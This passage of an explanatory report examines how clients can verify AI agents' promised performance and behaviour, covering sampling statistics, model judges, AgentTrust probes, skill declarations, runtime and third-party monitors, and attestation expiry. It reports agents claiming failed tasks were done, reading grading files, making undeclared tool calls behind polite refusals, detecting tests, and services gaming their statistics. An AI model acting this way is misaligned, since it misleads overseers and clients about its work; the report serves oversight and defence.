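Even with a reliable verdict on every job, A can't read B's true success rate directly from a sample. If B really succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the number of failures *X* in 100 jobs follows a binomial distribution. The chance of *k* or more failures is:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(100−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 100

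If B's claim is true, A should expect five failures on average and would see ten or more about 2.8% of the time. Ten failures are therefore fairly strong evidence against the claim, but not proof. If A applied this test to 100 agents that all kept their promise, it would wrongly accuse about three of them. The result also doesn't mean that B has a 2.8% chance of being honest, because that chance depends partly on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

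The test often misses moderate exaggeration:

| B's true success rate | Chance of ten or more failures in 100 jobs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 85% | 94% |

An agent that fails twice as often as it promised therefore goes undetected almost half the time. For the same reason, five failures in 100 jobs don't confirm a promised failure rate of 5%, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. A larger sample helps a great deal. In 1,000 jobs, an observed failure rate of 10% would be more than seven standard deviations above the promised 5%.

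Failures also tend to come in groups. If the network is down for five minutes, ten consecutive 30-second jobs may fail for the same reason. The formula counts them as ten independent failures, which makes B look worse than it should. A can spread its sample over many days, or count outages as well as failed jobs.

### Chosen jobs, easy jobs and missing failures

The calculation is valid only if the sampled jobs are typical of those B will do for A. B can make the sample unrepresentative without falsifying any verdicts.

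B could publish only its best results. If its true success rate is 90%, a batch of 100 jobs has five or fewer failures about 5.8% of the time. If B runs ten batches, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will show a success rate of 95% or higher. B could also keep testing until the rate looks good and then stop. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of agents that cause damage only in some runs, fixed its larger samples in advance for this reason. Testing each task only once can also miss intermittent faults. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs goes undetected 90% of the time with one test and about 19% of the time with 16 tests.

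The difficulty of the jobs matters as much as their number. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on one kind of question and 7.5% on the rest, so a tester could get almost any error rate between these figures by changing the mix of questions. Suppose B succeeds with 99% of small files and 80% of large ones. A test with nine small files for every large one gives a success rate of 97.1%, but a customer who sends equal numbers of each gets 89.5%. A should compare success rates for files like its own.

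A service can also leave failures out of its total. If B does 110 jobs, fails 15 and drops ten of the failures as "test runs", it can report five failures in 100 jobs, a 95% success rate, when its true rate is 86.4%. *FAER* (2026), an audit of model-training experiments, recommends keeping every failed and blocked run in a log that nobody can edit. In one stage of its own work, nine of 12 runs had halted, and a report on only the other three would have hidden this.

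Refusing difficult jobs has a similar effect. *ProbeAudit* (2026), a paper on AI systems that choose scientific experiments, warns that a system can look more accurate by abstaining more often. B could likewise turn down every large file and keep an excellent rate on the rest.

A can prevent most of this for its own orders by numbering them, choosing at random which to check, and not telling B which ones until the work is done. Every numbered order then needs a verdict, including those refused or cancelled. A has no such control over the other customers' jobs behind B's advertised 95%, so the reliability of that figure depends on who selected and counted those jobs.

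### When no program can check the quality

Suppose A orders a translation instead of a copy. A program can check whether the text arrived on time, whether any paragraphs are missing and usually whether it is in the right language. No simple check can show that the translation is good. A can pay people to judge it or use another language model, which is much cheaper.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares four models with human annotators. Under one scheme, annotators mark each error and its severity, and a formula deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. Under a simpler scheme, they mark errors and then choose an overall score themselves.

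The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667. In most settings, agreement was below this both between models and people and between one person and another. Almaghout and colleagues concede that the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. But if two competent reviewers often disagree, a promise that "95% of translations will be good" has no clear meaning until the contract names the reviewers and the scoring rules.

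The models also made some errors that people didn't. In a test of translation into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators and the models were both instructed to give these a score of zero. The annotators did, but the models gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. The models were also poor at finding minor errors, which matter more as translations improve and major errors become rare.

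Other results are more favourable. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score from three model judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three people, while pairs of people correlated at about 0.71. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of three scores is steadier than one person's score. The models also agreed with one another more than the people did, though models can share the same mistake. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports correlations between a model and native speakers above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and of at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Model judges can therefore be useful, but A needs results for its own language and type of text.

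*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, a November 2026 study of meme translation, calls the reliability of such judges "unsettled". It cites evidence that automatic quality measures give higher scores to literal translations of idioms and that models rate their own output more favourably. So if B translates with M, A shouldn't use M as the judge.

An imperfect judge can still help to estimate a failure rate if A knows how often it errs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the judge's error rates on a small set of answers that people have labelled. It then calculates the failure rate in the same way that IRIS estimates a substitute model's share of the traffic, with the judge's flags in place of tells. If the judge flags 80% of bad translations, 10% of good ones and 17% of B's, B's true failure rate is (17 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 10%. But if the judge really flags 13% of good translations, B's failure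 rate is only 6%. With 100 good translations in the labelled set, A could easily mistake 13% for 10%. *Noisy but Valid* therefore adds a margin for this uncertainty before it rejects a promised rate. With a small labelled set, the margin may be too wide to tell whether B kept its promise or narrowly broke it.

A judge can also abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives a verdict only when its measured uncertainty is below a limit. The paper uses human-labelled examples to set that limit so that, with high confidence, the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen level. A could send the remaining translations to a person, or record them as NotDetermined and track their number. The guarantee requires new jobs to resemble the labelled examples, so one established on French business letters wouldn't hold for Khmer poetry.

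## Comparing behaviour with declared capabilities

B can deliver an intact copy of the file on time and also read the folder next to it. No service-level objective for the copy would reveal this, because A got the result it requested. Finding such a violation requires comparing B's actions with the capabilities it declared.

*SkillProbe* (2026), a method for auditing skills, compares *D*, the set of capabilities that a skill's documentation declares, with *C*, the set that its code implements. If the two sets are equal, the declaration is accurate. If something is in *D* but not *C*, the documentation overstates what the skill can do, while anything in *C* but not *D* is a hidden function. A skill can have both faults. The same comparison works for an agent if *C* is what an observer saw it do. Reading the neighbouring folder would then be in B's *C* but not in its *D*.

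Examining an agent's declaration more closely doesn't show how the agent will behave. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) presents a system that screens agent cards for deceptive text, but acknowledges that an agent with a harmless card may still misbehave once a client hires it.

### Red Hat's weather agent

In August 2026, Red Hat presented AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests agents against their own cards. Its example is a weather agent whose card offers to look up current conditions for cities. AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test request, called probes:

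| Probe | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | The weather in Paris | Look it up |
| Out of scope | Scheduling a meeting for tomorrow at 2pm | Refuse |
| Near miss | How much snow Boston got last winter | Refuse, because this is not a question about current conditions |

A language model rates each written answer from 0 to 1 for compliance. AgentTrust also retrieves a trace of the tool calls the agent made while answering. The tools the agent called during in-scope probes form a baseline of normal behaviour, and a judge model decides whether each tool fits a skill on the card.

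The trace can only lower the text score. If the agent used a declared tool on an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the score. If the agent used an undeclared tool, or answered from memory where it should have called a tool, AgentTrust sets the score for that probe to zero. A single undeclared tool call also reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. Tool calls that failed because of a fault in the service behind them don't count.

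Red Hat describes three mismatches that this procedure can find. In the first, a user asks the weather agent for hiking trails near Denver. The agent calls its weather tool and returns the weather along with trail recommendations. The tool is declared, so AgentTrust halves the score. In another, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the agent describes the city's general climate without calling any tool. The answer may read well, but it scores zero because the card implies live data.

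The remaining mismatch is the hardest to detect. The agent receives an out-of-scope request and politely replies that it can only help with weather. The judge scores this refusal highly, say 0.95. But the trace shows that before refusing, the agent called a tool its card doesn't cover, perhaps one that searched the user's email. A client who saw only the reply would count this as good behaviour. With the trace, AgentTrust sets the agent's entire score to zero, however well it did on the other probes. Averaging the probe scores could have hidden the call, just as a high fidelity score can hide one serious mismatch.

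### How reliable the score is

The zeroing rule also magnifies mistakes. Agent cards list skills, not tools, so a tool counts as "undeclared" when a model judges that it fits none of the listed skills. A weather agent may need a tool that converts "Paris" into coordinates, and a strict judge could mark that tool as undeclared. If the judge made such a mistake in 1% of probes, independently, an honest agent would have about a 40% chance of losing its whole score in a test of 50 probes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

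Red Hat acknowledges that the judge is also a language model, so it may share the agent's faults, and a hostile agent could exploit known biases of such judges to get good scores. The baseline is also unreliable for agents with dozens of tools. For example, the weather agent might have a storm-warning tool that it calls only during hurricanes. If no in-scope probe mentions a hurricane, the tool won't be in the baseline, and its first legitimate use will look suspicious. AgentTrust also tests only single exchanges, not longer conversations.

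According to Red Hat, violations are most common on near-miss probes. Some of these violations may result from ambiguity in the card. The example card describes the skill as looking up current conditions but also tags it "forecast", so it's unclear whether the agent should answer a question about tomorrow's rain. Red Hat doesn't report how often AgentTrust's verdicts are right.

### What a list of tool calls leaves out

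AgentTrust needs access to the agent's trace to detect the polite refusal. A2A agents are opaque to their clients, so A would have only B's text unless B's operator provided the trace.

Even an accurate trace may not reveal what a tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its description mentions only the weather. In AgentTrust's trace, this would look like a normal call to a declared tool. Shi and colleagues used an automatic checker based on a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, and found mismatches in 9.93%. Most concerned the tool's purpose, and many descriptions listed functions that the code lacked, so fewer than 9.93%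 of the tools had hidden side effects.

Scripts cause the same problem, because the trace shows only that a script started. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool of the same name that monitors coding agents at a lower level. The tool runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its network traffic and system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. These records cover every program the agent starts, including scripts.

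Bühler and colleagues distinguish between obligations and prohibitions. A single system call can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, such as "never read a private key", but you can tell whether it met an obligation, such as following the developer's guidance, only when the run ends. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the usual tests, agents did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. In a separate security test, AgentSpy's general rules detected four of five categories of attack.

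### What 6,309 skill listings declared

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared declarations with code in 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

A skill's author can list tools in the header of SKILL.md. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. The researchers compared these declarations with the code for five classes of capability, including running shell commands, reading files and using the network.

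| Declaration compared with the code | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 166 | 22% |
| Left out something the skill could do | 300 | 39% |
| Listed something the skill could not do | 147 | 19% |
| Both faults | 157 | 20% |

In all, 457 declarations (59%) left out at least one capability, most often shell commands or network access. The share was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. The format has no field for access to passwords and other credentials, so the researchers couldn't check whether authors would have declared it.

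These omissions don't show that the skills' authors were dishonest. The field lists tools the agent may use without asking the user each time, and it doesn't restrict the others. An author who wants the user to approve every shell command should leave the shell off the list. Declaring too many tools can do more harm, because it removes confirmation prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Mobile apps, by contrast, usually ask for more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues explain that a phone blocks whatever an app hasn't requested, while nothing blocks a skill from doing what it hasn't declared.

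The sandbox runs revealed much less than the code. About half the listings could run shell commands, but the researchers saw this happen in only about one in twelve, because a single run uses only part of a skill's code. Even in these cases, the skill may not have been the cause, since in a smaller group of listings with comparison runs, the agent used the shell in every comparison run. Some skills contained a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration, but no instruction mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it.

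Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could derive a profile of each skill's capabilities from its code and sign it for that exact version. They haven't built such a system. Their figures depend on a scanner that no outside party has evaluated. It was built by Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work.

### Checking rules while the agent works

A check on live traffic can stop a forbidden action before it happens. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that does this for four requirements of the EU's data protection law. C-Trace turns every message and tool call into an event labelled with its purpose and the kinds of personal data it contains. Before each step, it checks everything that has happened so far against the rules, then allows the step, removes the offending data or blocks the step.

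The rule on consent shows why the history matters. For an event *e*ᵢ that uses personal data for a purpose π, such as marketing, the rule requires:

there is some *j* < *i* such that *e*ⱼ records the user's consent to π

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent that they agreed to marketing yesterday and want to sign up. When the agent tries to send a marketing email, C-Trace searches the earlier events for a consent record and finds only the user's claim. Consent counts only if the shop's own consent form recorded it, so C-Trace blocks the email and logs the attempt. A could set similar rules for B, such as letting B delete an original only after a comparison confirms that the copy matches.

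The researchers tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, with 400 attack dialogues each. They set up the agents not to refuse requests, so the results would reflect the monitor alone. Without a monitor, the shopping agent broke the consent rule in all 100 attacks that targeted that rule. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that checks individual messages for personal data, let 98% of these through because it doesn't keep track of earlier consent.

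C-Trace's own results depended on the labels:

| Quality of the labels | Highest attack success rate | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0% |
| 10% error rate | 12% | 16% |
| 50% error rate | 60% | 54% |

Missing labels caused the successful attacks and superfluous labels caused the false alarms. Each figure is the highest across the four agents and, for attacks, across all types of attack. Kahani and colleagues point out that the zeros confirm only that the logic of the rules works under ideal conditions. In practice, software has to recognise personal data in ordinary language, and it will make mistakes. The 10% row is therefore a better guide to what a user might expect, though real mistakes may not be as random as the ones the researchers introduced.

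### Zhou's twelve attacks

Zhou tested the framework of capability certificates, replay and a signed ledger against twelve kinds of attack. The paper's summary reports real-time detection of seven attack scenarios, but its detailed results show that the evidence varies in strength.

| Evidence | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Detected live, in a working group of five agents | Adding a tool; switching the model; replacing a tool's code; giving a helper agent more authority than allowed; delegating too many times; altering the ledger |
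| Tested only in unit tests, which run one piece of code on a prepared case | Forging a certificate chain; pooling the credentials of several agents; shifting blame to another agent |
| Found only afterwards | Planting false information in a tool's output; hijacking an agent with instructions that spread to later stages; hiding harmful links in the output |

In the seventh live scenario, an agent with a valid certificate secretly returned an attacker's text instead of running its model. Replay detected this, but only after the run had ended.

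The six attacks detected live all change something that has a fixed correct value, such as a hash, a signature, a model name or a delegation limit. In the three attacks found only afterwards, the agent may keep its approved model and tools while hostile text changes what it does with them. For the first two, the ledger helps an investigator trace where the text came in, but doesn't stop the attack. The framework is therefore much better at detecting changes to an agent's identity or configuration than changes in its behaviour.

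### What zero false alarms are worth

Zhou reports no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Bühler and colleagues had none in 50 runs, and Kahani and colleagues, with exact labels, had none in 50 ordinary dialogues per agent. The formula used earlier for replay checks puts the true false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than 3.3% after 90 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. A rate of 3.3% would mean 95 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 2,880 copies a day.

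This calculation assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary work, which Zhou's probably don't. If nobody changes a tool during a run, its hash has to match, so the comparison can't raise a false alarm. In practice, unnecessary alarms would come from harmless updates, and the reported runs don't measure how often those occur.

Seven detections in seven attempts are also weak evidence. Zhou chose the scenarios to exercise the framework's own checks, so the results show only that the checks catch the attacks they were designed for. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real attacks, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%.

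### Situations that no test covers

Any finite test covers only some of the situations an agent will meet. Suppose B's behaviour could depend on ten yes-or-no features of a job, such as whether the file is large or its name contains "payroll". There are 1,024 combinations, so 100 probes can cover fewer than a tenth of them. If B copies payroll files to a third site and no probe includes a payroll file, B will get a perfect score. The payroll job would pass through a monitor on live traffic, but the monitor would stop it only if a rule covered the case.

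A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can invalidate the measurement.

### Why a behavioural attestation has to expire

Even a good test describes an agent only as it was when tested. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates two conditions that evidence must meet. It must be valid, for example correctly signed and not revoked, and it must apply to the current state of the agent and its surroundings. If B passes a test on Monday and gets a new system prompt on Tuesday, Monday's attestation is still valid but may no longer apply.

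In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail service, then changed one detail of the service without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the field for a meeting's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field. Agents that had learned the old name kept using it, even when the tool's current description listed the new one.

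With complete documentation, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all of them. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. In 347 of their 348 failed runs, they told the user that the task was done. An attestation made before the change could have correctly recorded a 100% success rate for an agent that failed most of the time afterwards.

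These results also show that a hash of the agent's skills and tools is not enough to tell when an attestation should lapse. In four of the seven changes that Xu and colleagues tested, the meaning of a number changed but the tool's description did not, so a hash of the description would have stayed the same. Zhou's hash also leaves out the agent's memory. This makes sense for permissions, which shouldn't change whenever an agent learns something, but these agents failed because of their memory. A behavioural attestation should therefore state what the agent remembered when the test began.

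Switching to a better model can also lower an agent's performance. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), a coding agent's score on a standard test fell from 78.0% to 71.2% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.5, while another agent lost only 1.2 points from the same change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends retesting after any change to the prompt, the knowledge base, the tools or the model.

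For B, an attestation might record that 97 of 100 copies arrived on time between 1 and 3 December, along with the model version, the hashes of the prompt, skills and tools, and the contents of the memory. It would lapse when any of these changed, or on 31 December at the latest. The fixed date is necessary because the provider of a hosted model or a remote tool can alter it without B knowing. The date limits how long an outdated attestation stays in use.

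*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes lowering a certified score gradually instead of setting a fixed expiry date. It multiplies the score by e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the test and λ sets the speed of the decline, and adds random spot checks. If λ halves the score every 30 days, 0.95 falls to about 0.75 after ten days and 0.60 after twenty. An exponential decline is fastest at the start, although the paper describes it as slow at first and then faster. The lower score means that A has less reason to rely on the old result, not that B now fails more often.

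Aviation has rules for deciding when a change requires a new test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools used in certifying aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if the tool, its requirements and its environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, an analysis determines which parts of the approval need renewing. Without proof from the applicant, the approval lapses. For agents, this would mean that B has to show that a new prompt doesn't affect its copying, rather than A having to show that it does.

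Fully retesting B after every change could take about 155,000 test jobs a year, assuming that each of its ten tools changes once a week and that each change requires 299 jobs to support a claimed failure rate below 1%. Some of this work may be unnecessary. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured whether skills for finding items on a screen still helped after a switch to a larger model from the same provider. In two such switches, no skill detectably changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse, although some effects shifted by several percentage points. The study didn't cover switches between providers or to smaller models, and because it found no reversals, it couldn't test the situation that retesting is meant to catch. For a small update, B could reasonably start with a short test and repeat the full one only if the results had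 shifted. Until testing is finished, A could limit B to files that A could tolerate losing.

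## Third-party monitors

Someone has to count B's late copies before an attestation can include a success rate, and neither A nor B is neutral. B earns more if late copies go unrecorded, and A gets a refund if punctual copies count as late. Wu and Buyya (2010), in *Service Level Agreement (SLA) in Utility Computing Systems*, name three main concerns about monitoring: which party should do it, how to keep it fair, and where a violation begins. A precise objective settles the third. The other two depend on the monitor's position relative to A and B and on who pays it.

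### What a monitor sees from each position

*Managing Web Service Quality* (Skene, Raimondi and Emmerich, 2008) places monitors with the client, with the provider, or in an interceptor on the path between them. An agent also acts on other services, so a monitor can be placed with them too, which in A's case means at the second site's storage.

| Position | What it sees of A's job | What it could falsify | Private data it learns |
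|---|---|---|---|
| With B | When the order arrived, B's tool calls, reads on B's own disk | All of these | B's prompts, tools and other customers' jobs |
| With A | When A sent the order and when B replied | Both times | A's orders and B's answers |
| On the network between A and B | Both messages as they pass | Times, and the content of unsigned messages | Sizes and times if the traffic is encrypted, everything if the monitor decrypts it |
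| At the second site | The file's arrival, size and hash | All of these | The file, unless the site reveals only its size and hash |

The interceptor can time messages without any change to A's or B's software. Skene and colleagues turn each rule into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. For the rule "no more than one failure a minute", the machine starts a clock at a failure and reports a violation if another failure comes before the clock reaches 60 seconds. The machine doesn't search old records, so checking each message takes little computation.

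However, the interceptor can't confirm that A's job was done, because it sees B's "completed" message but not the file, which travels to the second site by another route. If A and B sign their messages, the interceptor can't alter them, but it can still delay one and make B look late.

### Promises that both sides can check

Skene, Emmerich and their colleagues at University College London (UCL) studied which agreements the parties can monitor. Their example has four events: the client sends a request (*x*), the service receives it (*y*), the service sends its response (*z*), and the client receives it (*w*). The client wants the total time, *w* − *x*, to stay below a limit. The client sees *x* and *w*, the service sees *y* and *z*, and the network operator sees all four.

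UCL's *A language for ASP SLAs* (2006) requires service-level agreements to be monitorable and safe. An agreement is monitorable if both parties can see the events it covers or have them reported by somebody they trust. It is safe if each party promises only what it can guarantee itself or has insured with someone else. If the service promises the client a short round trip, it has to pay for network delays that it neither causes nor sees. But if it promises only a short time between receiving a request and sending the reply, the client can't check whether it kept that promise.

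For response times, UCL found only one arrangement that meets both requirements. The network operator promises the client a response time for the whole round trip, and the service promises the operator a prompt response at the edge of the network. If the service is slow, it compensates the operator, who compensates the client. UCL's *Frequently asked questions*, a page about the project's contract language, says this would probably slow adoption because network operators weren't used to selling such guarantees.

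Being able to monitor an agreement doesn't let either party prove its case to an outsider. If A's log shows a late response and B's shows a punctual one, each knows whether the other is lying, but a judge can't tell from the logs alone. Under UCL's method, both sides submit logs, reconcile them, and calculate penalties from the reconciled version. The agreement also limits how inaccurate the logs may be. If the logs can't be reconciled, the dispute goes to an outside procedure, where it helps if a third party had trusted access to the monitoring.

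*Service-Level Agreements for Electronic Services* (Skene, Raimondi and Emmerich, 2010) argues that an agreement is effective only if its terms are hard to ignore. For firms that trade every day, detecting cheating may be enough, since the victim can stop trading with the cheat. But A and B may deal with each other only once, so A needs evidence that will convince someone else.

### Who can see that the file arrived in time

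No single party currently observes both the start and the end of A's 30 seconds, which run from the order to the arrival of the file. A observes when it sends the order and B observes when it receives it, but only the second site observes the file's arrival.

The start time is easy to establish. A puts the time in its signed order, and B returns a signed receipt, or refuses the order if the time differs from its own clock by more than a second. To establish the end time, the second site can let A and B read its state, or sign a receipt with the file's hash and arrival time. A and B can then calculate the delay, and so can an outsider who accepts the site's receipt. It is now mainly the storage company that could falsify the result, for example by reporting a delay of 31 seconds as 29.

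B's promise would then be monitorable but not yet safe, because the transfer depends on the storage company. Under UCL's rule, B needs a promise from that company, such as arrival within 20 seconds of a valid request. That leaves B 10 seconds for its own work.

Orzechowski and colleagues checked copies with a program that reads the storage service directly. It took about 32 readings per copy, and another customer's median response time didn't change even with 100 contracts open. Checking at the service therefore adds little load, provided the service gives the monitor timely access to its real state.

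A monitor at the second site can't check whether B kept its promise to touch nothing else. As with B's log, A gets independent evidence of a read only if the folder is on a server that B doesn't control.

### Monitors in protected hardware

Castillo, Brito and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trusted Service Monitoring*, try to make a monitor trustworthy even if the people who run it are not. They assume that the provider, the customer and the notary (the outside party that hosts the monitor) may all have reasons to lie. The monitor therefore runs in a TEE on the notary's machines:

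1. The provider and the customer both sign a configuration that says what to measure and how often. The monitor does nothing until it receives this file, and a later change requires a new monitor with new keys.
2. The monitor creates a signing key inside the TEE. The hardware's evidence ties the key to the approved monitoring software.
3. The monitor either sends test requests at fixed intervals or sits on the path and times real traffic. It signs each measurement.
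4. It puts the measurements into batches, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and publishes the signed root on a blockchain. Numbered batches reveal a missing one, and two missed batches in a row raise an alarm.
5. If the provider breaks the objective, a separate program produces a zero-knowledge proof of the violation. An insurer or arbitrator can check it without seeing the other measurements.

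Proofs are slow to make, so Castillo and colleagues suggest making them only for violations, disputes and audits. A contract could also require them only above a certain sum, such as $1,000.

The prototype ran on rented confidential machines that each cost $0.138 an hour, or about $100 a month. The monitored service stayed stable at up to 256 requests a second, about 920,000 an hour. At 512 a second, the slowest responses began to take longer. The paper's claim of over a million events an hour falls between these two rates.

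Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware, as Castillo and colleagues write, but only for the calculation, not for the measurements that go into it. Somebody who extracts the monitor's key from the TEE can sign false response times, and the proof will correctly show that those times break the objective. The notary has the physical access to the machine that the TEE.fail attack required.

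The notary also controls the network connection, so it could delay the provider's responses by half a second, and the monitor would accurately record that they came late. Comparing results from monitors at several hosts would expose this, unless the hosts colluded.

What the monitor tests matters just as much. The prototype sends its test requests to an address where the service reports its own health, but the copying experiments showed that a healthy service can still deliver a file late. For A's job, the monitor would have to request the file's hash from the second site instead.

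### A monitor for the registry

Agents also depend on registries, which can be compromised. SAGA, a system for governing agents, has a central registry that stores who owns each agent and which other agents may contact it. Before agent B can contact agent A, it asks the registry, which checks A's rules and gives B a one-time key. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) demonstrates 16 attacks that a compromised registry could make. For example, it could register an agent without checking its owner's identity, or confirm that it had revoked an agent without doing so.

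Their monitor compares what the registry tells its users with what it writes down. The cloud operator records each request and reply before the registry's own code can touch them, and reads the database separately. A program called the verifier keeps its own model of what the database should contain. It checks three rules:

- Every request that should change the database has exactly one matching change within a time window *W*, and it is the correct change.
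- Every change has exactly one matching request.
- Every reply is correct given the contents of the database at that moment.

Suppose A revokes an agent, and the registry replies "done" but writes nothing. No matching change appears within the window *W*, so the verifier raises an alarm. With a short window, the verifier would also flag honest changes that were slow, while a long one would give an attacker more time. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, which allows for traffic between the east and west coasts of the United States.

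In a one-minute test in which the registry corrupted 30% of requests, the monitor detected every attack after a short delay, and the registry kept about 95% of its normal throughput. The alternative is to require several copies of the registry to agree on every operation, even when some copies give false answers. This prevents most attacks instead of detecting them, but throughput fell to about 1% of normal. It may still suit agents with dangerous permissions. Setting up a contact took about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.3, compared with 8 to 34 seconds of model processing in the example tasks.

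The monitor itself must be trusted a great deal. The registry and its database each run as 2*f* + 1 copies, of which at most *f* may be dishonest. But there is only one verifier, and both it and the cloud operator must be honest. The operator also sees decrypted requests, including logins. Neither the monitor nor the agreement protocol can stop the registry from leaking private data, since data can leak without changing the database.

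Users who don't trust the cloud operator can test the registry themselves. Laws and colleagues have an auditor make requests whose correct answers are known, such as contacting an agent it has just revoked. If the registry cheats on a share α of requests, each check catches cheating with probability *q*, and the auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is:

δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)^*m*)

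With four perfect checks every 15 seconds, the expected time to detection is about 20 seconds if the registry cheats on 30% of requests, 6 minutes at 1% and an hour at 0.1%. The formula assumes that the registry can't distinguish the auditor from other users and treats them all alike. A registry that cheats only A will pass every test that A's competitors run, but the operator's monitor would still catch it because the monitor checks everybody's requests.

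### Scanners whose keys agents already know

In *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, Pelto (2026) proposes that independent services called scanners score agents. The document is an internet draft, a working text with no official standing, and was set to expire on 6 October 2026. Each agent gets the scanners' public keys once, when it joins the network, and can then check any scanner's signature without contacting a central server.

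An agent sends a scanner some text, such as a prompt and its answer, along with the result of a small computation, so that mass requests take a lot of computing power. The scanner rates the text from 0 to 1 for incoherence, invented content and signs of misalignment, and signs the ratings. The agent adds its own signature and passes the result on. Other agents calculate a trust score from such results, and the score falls if no new ones arrive. To become "trusted", an agent needs results from at least three different scanners and must regularly signal that it is still running over at least two hours. An agent's statements about itself don't count towards its standing in the network.

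Scanners must be independent of one another and of the agents they measure, and must publish their methods. The protocol relies on a majority of them, so it tolerates a dishonest minority. If each of three scanners had a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 2.8%. If one company secretly ran all three, that chance would be 10%. Whoever compiles the list of keys therefore has to know who owns each scanner, which the keys don't show.

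A larger problem is that the agent chooses which text to submit. B could submit polite, coherent answers and leave out the job in which it read the neighbouring folder. AgentTrust at least checks the tool calls behind an answer. The scanners also receive a lot of customer data, since each request can contain up to 100,000 characters of a customer's conversation. Pelto acknowledges that the scores measure deviation from expected behaviour and are a sign of risk rather than a verdict.

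### Results posted on a blockchain

A blockchain registry gives monitors a public place to post results that nobody can quietly delete. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines separate registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and validation. In the validation registry, the agent's owner names a validator and asks it to check a piece of work, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100.

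This makes B's requests for validation public, but B still chooses the validator, and the standard leaves payment and penalties to others. It also sets no limit on how many validators may be dishonest. The number of agents registered under the standard is therefore a poor measure of how much checking takes place. It would be more useful to count only completed validations by parties the agent neither chose nor paid.

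Validators can rely on different kinds of evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised systems through which agents trade, compares zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs with "optimistic" receipts, which stand unless somebody challenges them within a set period. One honest challenger is enough, but must see the evidence and act in time. As with TRACE, none of these kinds of evidence shows that A's file arrived unless it covers the arrival itself.

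The designs differ in whom they allow to be dishonest:

| Design | Who may be dishonest | What still has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Castillo and colleagues | The provider, the customer and, for the most part, the notary | The TEE keeps its key, and nobody delays the monitor's traffic |
| The SAGA monitor | Up to *f* of 2*f* + 1 copies of the registry, and a minority of database copies | The verifier and the cloud operator are honest |
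| NBTP | A minority of scanners | The key list is right, and the scanners are independent |
| ERC-8004 | No general limit | The customer has a reason to trust the chosen validator |
| Optimistic receipts | All challengers but one | The honest one checks in time |

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

These limits help little if the monitor's income depends on pleasing B. The best evidence about this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the customer.

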